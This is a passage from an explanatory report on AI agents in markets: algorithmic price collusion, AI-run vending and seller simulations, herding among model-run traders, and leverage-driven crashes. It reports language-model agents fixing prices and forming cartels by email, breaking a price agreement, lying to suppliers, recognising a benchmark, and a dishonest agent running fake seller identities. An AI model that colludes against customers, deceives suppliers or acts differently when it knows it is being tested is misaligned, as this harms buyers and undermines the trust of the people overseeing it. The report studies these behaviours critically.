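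The learners chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They experimented a lot at first and less over time. Once their strategies stopped changing, they usually captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. In the standard setting, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the old price over the next several rounds. The first seller usually lost more from its cut than it gained. Nobody had programmed this retaliation, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

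Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because companies rarely disclose how they set prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, as *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often they changed prices. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes. If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

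In the 2020 version of their study, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 9% on average. In markets with two stations, margins rose 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did. The increase started about a year after both had adopted, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. But the researchers couldn't see the software itself, so they couldn't tell whether it learned to retaliate, followed rules that a person wrote, or did something else.

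### Collusion or unfinished learning?

Calvano's sellers needed roughly a million rounds to converge on high prices. If sellers changed prices once an hour, that would take about 114 years, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) treats this as a serious problem for the claim that such learning explains real prices. A seller also can't learn about retaliation while its rival is still choosing prices at random, because those prices don't respond to anything the seller does.

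A high price can also persist because the sellers have stopped trying other prices. The two shops from the start of the report earn $100 each if both charge the high price and $70 each if both charge the low one, but a shop that charges the low price alone earns $130. A basic Q-learner updates only the score of the price it charged. If it last tried the low price when its rival was also charging it, it recorded $70. It now earns $100 at the high price, so it stays there. It would earn $130 if it tried the low price while its rival charged the high one, but it doesn't discover this because it no longer experiments.

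John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to this way of updating. In their simulations, prices ended up much closer to competitive levels when sellers also updated the scores of prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports other work in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude at all. It also cites a study in which collusion broke down when sellers entered a market they hadn't trained in, and finds little evidence that companies set prices by Q-learning.

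AI sellers may keep prices high because they haven't learned that a lower price would earn them more, or because they expect rivals to retaliate if they cut prices. Customers pay just as much either way, but the first kind of high price may collapse as soon as one seller experiments with a lower one, while the second is designed to survive such experiments. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore warns against treating every price above the competitive level as collusion. The distinction is awkward for regulators because a test that looks for retaliation can miss high prices that don't rely on it, as *Learning to Charge More* points out.

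Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both kinds among trading algorithms before they added the planning module described in the last section. Their informed speculators were Q-learners who profited most as a group by trading cautiously, so that the price revealed little of what they knew. When random trading by others was light, the speculators could detect a rival's aggressive trading from the price and punish it. When it was heavy they couldn't, but they still traded cautiously, because aggressive trades sometimes lost a lot of money by bad luck and the learners seldom tried them again. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

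Other software learns faster, which is the strongest answer to the complaint about slow learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that, in some runs, more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices much sooner in the same kind of market, and neither seller could earn more by changing only its own strategy. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, also seems to collude sooner but for lower profits, according to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). When a deep Q-learner was paired with an ordinary one, it exploited the slower learner instead of colluding. Two companies with different software may therefore find it harder to collude than these experiments suggest, because most of them pair identical learners.

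### Language models that fear price wars

Language models don't need a million rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit from up to the last 100 rounds, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or the possibility that the competitor was a computer.

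The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the Nash level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to a monopolist's. Some agents priced above the monopoly level. When asked, GPT-4 agents with the first prompt also answered that undercutting sells more, so the second prompt seems to have changed the emphasis rather than added new information.

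Language-model traders can miss the competitive price in a double auction without colluding, so high prices alone don't show that AI sellers are colluding. Fish and colleagues have better evidence. Their agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them over several rounds, much as Calvano's Q-learners did. The agents also wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from early rounds, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run.

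Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so fear of one is probably just one of several causes of the high prices. Still, the main results held in a later test with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4. They are also becoming more relevant because, as Fish and colleagues note, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

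### Five firms in the Agent Bazaar

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found nearly the opposite. Five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each started with $500, paid $1 for every unit it stocked and $2 a day in overhead, and left the market for good if its cash fell below zero. An average of 30 customers arrived each day, and each customer looked at a limited number of firms and bought from the cheapest.

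All five firms in a market ran on the same model. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of the GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt, while every Claude Sonnet 4.6 firm survived. The failing firms had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The survivors in those markets then raised their prices, which averaged $3.42 with Gemini and $3.69 with GPT-5.4. The Sonnet firms' prices settled at $1.94 and barely moved.

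The crash resembles one turn of an Edgeworth cycle, in which prices slide and then jump. Here, though, the jump comes after competitors have disappeared, and since nobody replaces them, nothing pushes prices down again. In a real market, a price of more than three times cost would attract a new seller. The bankruptcies are therefore probably better evidence of how these models compete than the monopoly prices are of where a real market would end up.

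The rules also made survival difficult. A firm that gets an equal share of customers, six a day, has to charge $1.33 to cover its overhead and the $1 it pays per unit, so it can go bankrupt without ever selling below $1. Karten and colleagues' profit formula also deducts 5% of a firm's cash every day, which shrinks an idle reserve by about half in two weeks and leaves firms little cash to survive a price war.

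### Why did comparison shopping make collapse likelier?

Textbooks treat comparison shopping as good for buyers. In the Bazaar, letting each customer see more firms made bankruptcies more common. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If all five firms charge different prices and have enough stock, 30 customers divide between them like this on average:

| Firm | Customers see 1 firm | Customers see 3 firms | Customers see 5 firms |
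|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dearest | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A firm gains nothing by undercutting if each customer sees only one seller. If customers see all five, the cheapest firm makes every sale, even if it is only a cent cheaper. The other four still have to pay their overhead, so they must undercut it or run out of money. Karten and colleagues also suggest that firms cut prices more aggressively when they can see more of their rivals' prices.

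As a remedy, they first tried a "stabilizing firm", an agent with different instructions. It was told to keep its price above its full costs, refuse to match rivals' price cuts and buy stock conservatively. It also reviewed its most successful past days before deciding. The table gives the share of firms that went bankrupt, where the paper reports it.

| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
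|---|---|---|---|
| No stabilizing firms, customers see 3 | 87% | 67% | 0% |
| Three stabilizing firms, customers see 1 | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Three stabilizing firms, customers see 3 | over 80% | over 80% | – |
| Five stabilizing firms, customers see 3 | 7% | – | – |
| Five stabilizing firms, customers see 5 | over 65% | over 65% | over 65% |

With GPT-5.4, more firms failed when three were stabilizing firms than when none were, but that may be chance. Each setting had three runs of five firms, so 67% is 10 of 15 firms and 87% is 13. Firms in the same market also tend to fail together, so the evidence is closer to three observations than to 15. The gap between Sonnet's zero failures and Gemini's 13 is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences are not.

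The last row is probably the most informative. Even when all five firms had orders to hold their prices, most of them failed if customers could see all five. Some of these failures may have had little to do with a price war. When the cheapest seller takes every sale, firms with higher prices have no customers, and pricing above cost doesn't help them.

### Training a firm to hold its price

Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on simulated markets, rewarding it for profit and market health. They began training with five stabilizing firms and replaced some with ordinary competitors as results improved. Firm survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the price steadied near $2. The survival rate of ordinary firms that competed with the trained ones also rose, from zero to 68%.

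The trained model competed against fixed copies of the untrained one, so its opponents never adapted to it. A rival that learned the model would always hold at $2 could undercut it every day by charging $1.99. The training markets also lasted only 32 days, so we can't tell whether the price would have stayed steady for a year.

In a second scenario, about fraud, 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers. One dishonest agent secretly ran several of the sellers and replaced any identity whose reputation had collapsed. When it controlled three sellers, it took less than 5% of revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids, so honest trade probably suffered as well. With training, a buyer detected 92% of the fraudulent listings, up from 88%.

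### Is a stabilizing firm a cartel member?

A stabilizing firm, which refuses to follow its rivals' price cuts, resembles a loyal cartel member. The difference is that a cartel member punishes anyone who undercuts, while a stabilizing firm holds its price and lets the rival take its customers. But if all five firms are stabilizing firms, nobody undercuts, and customers pay the same as they would to a cartel charging that price.

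The instructions combine two rules with different effects. "Never sell below full cost" prevents ruinous prices but still lets firms compete down to about $1.33, if they share the customers equally. "Don't follow rivals below your target price" removes competition above that level too. Stabilizing firms received both rules and advice to buy less stock, so the experiment can't show whether the first, milder rule would have been enough. That rule would be worth testing on its own, because competition law restricts what sellers may agree about prices.

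The paper's overall score has the same problem, because none of its four equally weighted parts (stability, integrity, welfare and profitability) measures what customers pay. "Welfare" here means the share of markets that survive. A steady cartel that kept every member in business would do well on three of the four parts. The trained model had the highest overall score at 0.79, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

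Even in Sonnet's calm market, we can't tell whether the $1.94 price reflects healthy competition or firms tacitly holding back from undercutting one another, because Karten and colleagues don't calculate a Nash price. At that price and six sales a day, each firm clears $3.64 after overhead but before the tax on cash, which is comfortable for a business this size.

### Vending machines with email

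The sellers described so far could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another.

Earlier models fixed prices by email. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in early 2026. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 as the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

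These agreements didn't necessarily last. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells a July game in which the competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all bought drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched that price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management never intervened in these games, whatever the agents reported.

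A seller has little reason to keep a promise to charge $2.15 if charging a cent less wins every customer and brings no later penalty. Calvano's Q-learners couldn't make promises, but their arrangement was more durable because they retaliated against price cuts.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the latest Arena results, from four games in September. None of the three models colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times across its runs and rejected it each time. The market didn't collapse either, though competition appears to have reduced the models' earnings. From a start of $500, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530 (27% less than when it ran a machine alone), Opus 5.5 with $8,094 (12% less) and Grok 4.7 with $7,930 (25% less).

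Four games are too few to show that newer models no longer fix prices, and all three models still lied to their suppliers. Models may also behave differently if they can identify a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the single-player version in November and recalled details from the paper describing it. There is no sign that this explains Opus 5.5's restraint, but it makes good behaviour in a well-known benchmark less reassuring.

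### What tips a market one way or the other?

GPT-5.2 kept prices high in Calvano's market, while GPT-5.4 went bankrupt in the Bazaar. The difference between model versions seems unlikely to explain this, because the gains from undercutting also differed greatly between the two markets. In Calvano's, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.73 while its rival's price stays the same earns about 20% more profit, because many customers still prefer the rival's product. When products are identical and every customer compares prices, as with the phone chargers, a much smaller cut nearly doubles profit. The Bazaar also had five sellers instead of two, which makes a common price harder to maintain. Its firms saw only their last three days of results, compared with 100 rounds in Calvano's market, so they had little chance to notice that their price cuts provoked retaliation.

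High prices therefore seem most likely when a few sellers with different products can watch each other's prices for a long time and care about future profit. Prompts that stress profit also make high prices more likely. Cycles are more likely when sellers respond only to current prices and some customers don't compare prices, since those customers make it profitable to raise prices sharply again. But sellers that care about future profit can still cycle. Timo Klein found that Q-learners taking turns setting prices settled on a fixed high price when they had few prices to choose from. When they had many, they increasingly cycled, though prices stayed above the competitive level.

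Prices stay near cost without bankrupting sellers if the sellers avoid selling at a loss and have either low fixed expenses or enough customers to cover them. Collapse is more likely if sellers have high overhead and little cash in reserve, and lose every customer to a slightly cheaper rival. The outcome also depends on which model runs the sellers, as Sonnet's survival showed, but nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time with the same model.

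AI shopping agents could let every buyer check more sellers. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, expects agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets costs money. If every buyer's agent checks every seller, markets will move towards the right-hand column of the Bazaar table, where prices are under the most pressure and most firms have no customers. Karten and colleagues note that Shahidi's paper also anticipates congestion and efforts by sellers to obscure their prices, which would weaken that pressure. Shopping agents like those in Magentic Marketplace would also weaken it, because they usually took the first offer when they could have compared several.

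## When do agents built on similar models act as a herd?

All five firms in each Agent Bazaar market ran on the same model, and firms in the same market tended to fail together. They were also competing for the same customers, so the shared model may not have been the cause. Agents can move together for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Copying, thinking alike and changing together

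Agents may copy one another. Suppose a share costs $50 and is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. Traders decide in turn, after seeing earlier choices, and each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two get favorable tips and buy. The third gets an unfavorable tip, which cancels one of the favorable ones, so the share is still worth $70 on average and the third trader buys too. Everyone afterwards reasons the same way and buys regardless of their own tip, which is called an information cascade. If the first two tips agree, there is a 16% chance that both are wrong and that the whole crowd follows them.

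The cascade depends on the price staying at $50. If the price rose to reflect what each purchase revealed, it would reach about $84 after two purchases. The third trader, whose information implies a value of $70, would then sell.

Agents can also act alike without seeing one another. If a thousand funds give the same earnings report to the same model, many of them may sell within a minute because the model interprets the report the same way each time. Hiding each fund's trades from the others wouldn't prevent these sales, though it would stop a cascade, in which funds sell because they see others selling.

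Finally, a vendor may update a model that many agents use. Agents that had been trading differently could then all change their behaviour on the same day, even without any news.

### A thousand agents that count as two

Suppose *N* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total error contains *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

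(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first part shrinks towards zero as agents join. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it never shrinks. Independent agents would have an average error with variance σ²/*n*, so we can ask how many of them would do as well as the correlated group. The answer is

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
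| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 2.1 |

With a correlation of 0.48, averaging the estimates of a thousand agents is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent ones. It reduces the typical error by only 31%, compared with 97% if all thousand were independent. Even with a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two agents, the average is no more accurate than that of 20 independent agents.

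The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. A constant bias that all the agents share, like the extra tenth of a jar in the earlier jam example, has to be added separately.

### Do stronger models make more similar errors?

The figure of 0.48 comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and fundamental value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and its answers were averaged. The paper then estimated how strongly each model traded to close the gap between price and value, and subtracted that part of its behaviour. The remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over even a very large group of models could not reduce this variance below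 0.010, which is 48% of the single-model variance.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of models, using two general measures of capability, neither of which tests trading. With one measure, a pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs. With the other measure, they explained 58%. Of these two factors, only capability was statistically significant. If this holds up, buying models from several companies may diversify a market less than one would hope.

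The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. One erratic model could lower six correlations, so the usual significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The paper's appendix lists eight models rather than seven, two from each of four companies. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. The remainders also aren't necessarily mistakes, because two models that both react sensibly to volatility would have correlated remainders too.

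Weaker models may also look less alike simply because they are less consistent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) replayed real trading situations to the same model three times, requiring it to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, while two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. Copies of a model that inconsistent might make quite different trades even when they see identical information, so they would be less likely to trade together than copies of a steadier model.

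Larger studies outside trading are consistent with Ross's result. According to Ross and colleagues, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models chose their wrong answers at random on a four-option test, they would match only a third of the time. Goel and colleagues found in the same year that this kind of agreement increases as models become more capable.

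### When everyone reads the same false story

Correlated behaviour can help a market if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a share whose value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, using one model per market. The price followed the value more closely as the number of model-run traders increased.

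In markets without random traders, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. This ranking matched how aggressively each model traded on a given gap, and Sonnet, the most capable model, had the largest average gap. The model-run traders could easily beat random traders because they received a noisy estimate of the share's value, while random traders ignored value.

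Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. When the commentary was mixed, the agents still tracked value better than random traders did. In other runs, all eight pieces said that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. If the estimate is $120 and the price is $110, an agent should buy. But an agent that believes the estimate is 25% too high will value the share at only $96 and sell. In markets made up entirely of agents given this commentary, the price missed the true value by five to seven times as much as it did with random traders alone. Only 54% of Haiku's orders, 68% of Gemini's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three under mixed commentary.

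The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents would follow instructions. A milder test would let the agents decide whether to believe the commentary. There were also few runs, with five per condition in the basic market and three in the commentary experiment.

The market runs also don't directly test the claim in the paper's title. Each run used a single model, so the results don't show that a population of stronger models is more dangerous than one of weaker models. They show that a shared source of information can synchronise agents. Mixing models from different companies would remove the part of the correlation that comes from a shared model, but every model would still read the same commentary. The agents in this simulation also started with identical portfolios, so they tended to run out of cash or shares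 at similar times. That effect would be weaker among owners with different holdings.

### Why did models herd less than people?

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded a share much like the one in the cascade example. Each participant received a private tip that was right 70% of the time, and said in advance what they would do after a good tip and after a bad one. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all of which are now old.

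In one version, the price moved enough after each trade to make copying pointless. The models followed their own tips in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. They never followed the crowd against their own tip, while people did so in about 5% of decisions.

In another version, the market maker who set the price wasn't sure whether there had been any news, so the price moved too slowly and copying other traders could be profitable. The models followed their own tips 97% of the time and again never herded, while people followed theirs 51% of the time and herded in about 6% of decisions.

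The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored what those trades revealed and calculated that the share was worth 70 after a good tip and 30 after a bad one. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. Copying earlier traders would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions.

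A company seeking profit has a reason to correct this. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions. Hansen and Lee (2026), which has the same title, reports that this advice raised the average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95 units of the experiment's currency. The models were following advice rather than discovering a strategy, but trading firms can also give their agents advice.

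Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and say they are not studying monoculture, so their result is compatible with Ross's. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each receive a separate tip that is right 70% of the time, and all of them act on it. About 700 will trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one. If they all receive the same tip, all 1,000 will trade the same way, and 30% of the time they will be wrong. No agent copies another in either case, so the outcome depends on whether they have different information.

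Private tips may be rare among agents that read the same news feeds and company reports. Ren and colleagues also cite a study in which models copied analysts' ratings included in their prompts. If many agents receive the same ratings, following them would produce the same herding as copying one another.

Hansen and Lee also found a shared weakness in another test, where they coloured the tips. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed their tips in 98.5% of decisions. When they swapped the colours, the rate fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models would have bought on bad news and sold on good. Models can evidently keep a habit learned from human writing despite explicit instructions, and many models trained on similar writing may share it.

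### The best choice for each can be worse for all

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or a few similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that this can leave society worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than each alternative, because its users make the same errors.

Suppose three investors decide by majority whether to fund a project, and each uses a different adviser who is right 65% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, the majority is right 72% of the time. Each investor could get better advice by switching to a model that is right 70% of the time. But if all three switch to that model, they always agree, so the majority is right only 70% of the time.

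Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, looked for this loss in daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a recommendation, they all recommended Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 64.9% of the time.

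The correlation is good evidence that the models share a preference for buying, but weak evidence that they reason almost identically. Models that all recommend the same share are necessarily right or wrong together, and three people who said Buy every day without looking would have a correlation of 1. Zhang also compared only the 189 cases in which all three models recommended Buy or Sell, not Hold. DeepSeek recommended Sell 27.5% of the time overall but hardly ever in those cases, so leaving out the other cases probably removed much of the disagreement.

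*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a study in which ten specially trained forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. These estimates vary so much partly because they measure different things, but all of them imply that adding models brings much less independence than the number of models suggests.

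### Fifty managers and one chipmaker

To separate copying from shared reasoning, researchers need agents that can't see one another. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money to trade at live market prices from 1 to 9 October. Fifty agents ran on each of four models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), in five groups of ten. For each model, the agents in one group worked alone, while those in the other four could read messages or notes from their own group.

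All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that worked alone. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Someone who watched only the communicating groups might have concluded that the idea spread from agent to agent.

Communication did matter for other models. Two isolated DeepSeek agents had, on average, 14% of their money in the same investments, not counting a fund that tracks the US market. In the groups that communicated, the figure was 30% to 40%. For Grok, it was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% in the groups with message boards. Grok agents that instead read one another's notes overlapped by only 11%, and at least five of them wrote that they were avoiding crowded shares or didn't want to copy. Seeing what others hold can therefore also help agents spread out, as players in the minority game want to do.

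Because of a queue, some agents started work too early to see a colleague's latest message. Fayaz et al. used this to test the message's effect. Agents that could see it were about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of at least eight words from it, but they detected no effect on that morning's trades. Positions and rules spread over several days instead. In one Opus group, all ten agents ended up with orders to sell TSMC automatically if it fell to a set price between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440.

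The groups differed most clearly in when their members sold. In isolated groups, 14% to 53% of sales came within half an hour of another member selling the same share. In communicating groups, 40% to 91% did, and each group's figure was higher than that of the isolated group running on the same model.

There was only one group for each combination of model and form of communication, so chance events early in a group's history could explain some of the differences. All four models also delegated research to the same set of other models, which may have made even isolated agents more alike. The agents traded with simulated money, so their orders couldn't move the price.

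### Has anyone measured herding with real money?

Ren and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. But Barton and colleagues had already published figures on how closely agents moved together when trading real money.

Barton and colleagues ran a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 agents, all running on the same Qwen3 model, to trade 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes). On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same coin within an hour. The average overlap between two agents' holdings, measured as the number of coins both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the tournament. The researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes.

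The rush into one coin is striking, but the other two figures are harder to interpret. The tournament periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so the agents' choices would overlap more over time even if they chose at random. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales within ten minutes could easily be a coincidence. The record doesn't show whether the agents copied each other or reacted to the same information, and it comes from the company that ran the system.

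Barton and colleagues have better evidence on one kind of shared information. In a later system, where most agents ran on Qwen 3.7 Plus and most accounts used simulated money, the agents saw a list of nine assets, including the three whose prices had risen most. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, though the two were otherwise very similar. Nearly half of all new positions were in the nine listed assets, compared with the 9% expected if agents had chosen at random. The designer of a trading screen can thus lead agents to buy the same assets without changing the model or letting the agents communicate.

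Nobody seems to have measured, in a live market with real money, how much more alike AI agents trade than their shared information would explain. This measurement would require records from several companies of what their agents saw and when they traded.

### What if the model changes overnight?

Agents whose actions usually cancel out can still move together when their model changes. Suppose a thousand agents each have an even chance of buying or selling one share. The difference between purchases and sales would typically be about 32. If an update raises each agent's chance of selling to 55%, sales will exceed purchases by about 100 on average. This would affect the market immediately, even though the change might be too small to notice in any one agent.

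Real updates can have much larger effects. In Ouyang and Sui's bubble experiment, Llama 3.1 70B mispriced the share badly and the newer Llama 3.3 70B hardly at all. Updating from the older model to the newer one would have calmed the market, but a change in the other direction would have destabilised it. Ren and colleagues found that research on operational failures has focused on deliberate attacks rather than ordinary events such as vendors' updates and outages.

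ChatGPT outages offer some evidence of what happens when many users lose a model at once. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%, and signs of disagreement among investors increased. Share price volatility fell by 9%, and the part of it common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had been making investors' beliefs more alike and turning their separate errors into a shared one.

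The study had no data on what people asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, and prices may have been calmer partly because there was less trading. The people it studied took advice from a model and could keep trading without it. Agents that run on the model would have to stop, which could make prices less stable if they had been placing many of the market's orders.

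## How does a small disturbance become a crash?

When an update makes a thousand agents slightly more likely to sell, they might sell 100 more shares than they buy and lower the price by a dollar. The price usually stops falling there, because other investors see a bargain and buy. A crash happens when falling prices cause more selling, and the best understood mechanism for this is borrowing.

### One dollar and three funds

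A fund's leverage is the value of its holdings divided by its own money. Suppose fund A owns 1,000 shares at $100 each. It paid for them with $20,000 of its own and $80,000 borrowed from a bank, so its leverage is 5, the most the bank allows. The price then falls to $99. The shares are now worth $99,000 and the fund still owes $80,000, so its own money has shrunk to $19,000. At a leverage of 5 it can hold only $95,000 of shares, so the bank demands that it reduce its holdings, which is called a margin call, and the fund has to sell $4,000 worth, or about 40 shares.

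If every 100 shares sold lower the price by $1, this sale takes the price to about $98.60. That puts Fund A over its limit again, so it sells another 16 shares, then 6, and so on until the price stops falling at $98.34.

Funds B and C also own 1,000 shares each but have borrowed slightly less, so they reach the same limit at $98.50 and $98.20. Where the price stops depends on how many of the funds have borrowed:

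| Funds with loans | Price stops at |
|---|---|
| None | $99.00 |
| A | $98.34 |
| A and B | $98.05 |
| A, B and C | about $86 |

Fund A's sales push the price past B's limit, and the two funds' sales then push it past C's. Each fund at its limit sells about 40 shares for every dollar the price falls, which lowers the price by another 40 cents. With two funds selling, each dollar of decline leads to a further 80 cents, so the falls shrink and die out. A third fund raises that to $1.20, so each fall is larger than the last. The falls start to shrink only when the funds have too few shares left to keep the crash going.

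The loan agreements force the funds to sell, even though none has panicked or misjudged the share's value. Replacing their managers with more capable AI agents therefore wouldn't help once the price had started to fall. A capable agent might borrow less in the first place, but it would earn less in good times.

### Crashes without bad news

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates a market with this mechanism. The market has ten funds and some noise traders, but no trend followers. The funds buy shares only when the price is below fundamental value, and they buy more as the price falls further below it.

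When the funds couldn't borrow, price changes followed a nearly normal distribution and were slightly smaller than with noise traders alone. When the funds could reach a leverage of 10, most price changes became smaller still, but very large falls became much more common. The random trading that set off a crash was usually ordinary. Funds below their leverage limit cushioned a fall by buying, but funds at the limit had to sell. All the largest falls happened when at least one fund was at its limit.

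Calm periods encourage borrowing in this market. The most aggressive funds earn the highest returns and attract more of investors' money, so average leverage rises until a crash ruins many of these funds, and then leverage starts to build again. This resembles churn, although it takes a little random trading to set off each crash.

Thurner and colleagues also tested a common precaution, in which banks lower the leverage limit when prices become volatile. The precaution increased defaults when the maximum leverage was between 7 and 15, because tighter limits forced every fund to sell at the same time. A rule that protects one bank from one fund can increase defaults if every bank adopts it.

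The crashes depend on the funds selling shares when they get into trouble. If the banks took over the shares and held them, the feedback would disappear. Leverage may also explain less than the paper's title suggests. In the simulated market of *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), leverage produced the extreme price changes, but volatility clustered because traders were only weakly anchored to fundamental value.

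### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

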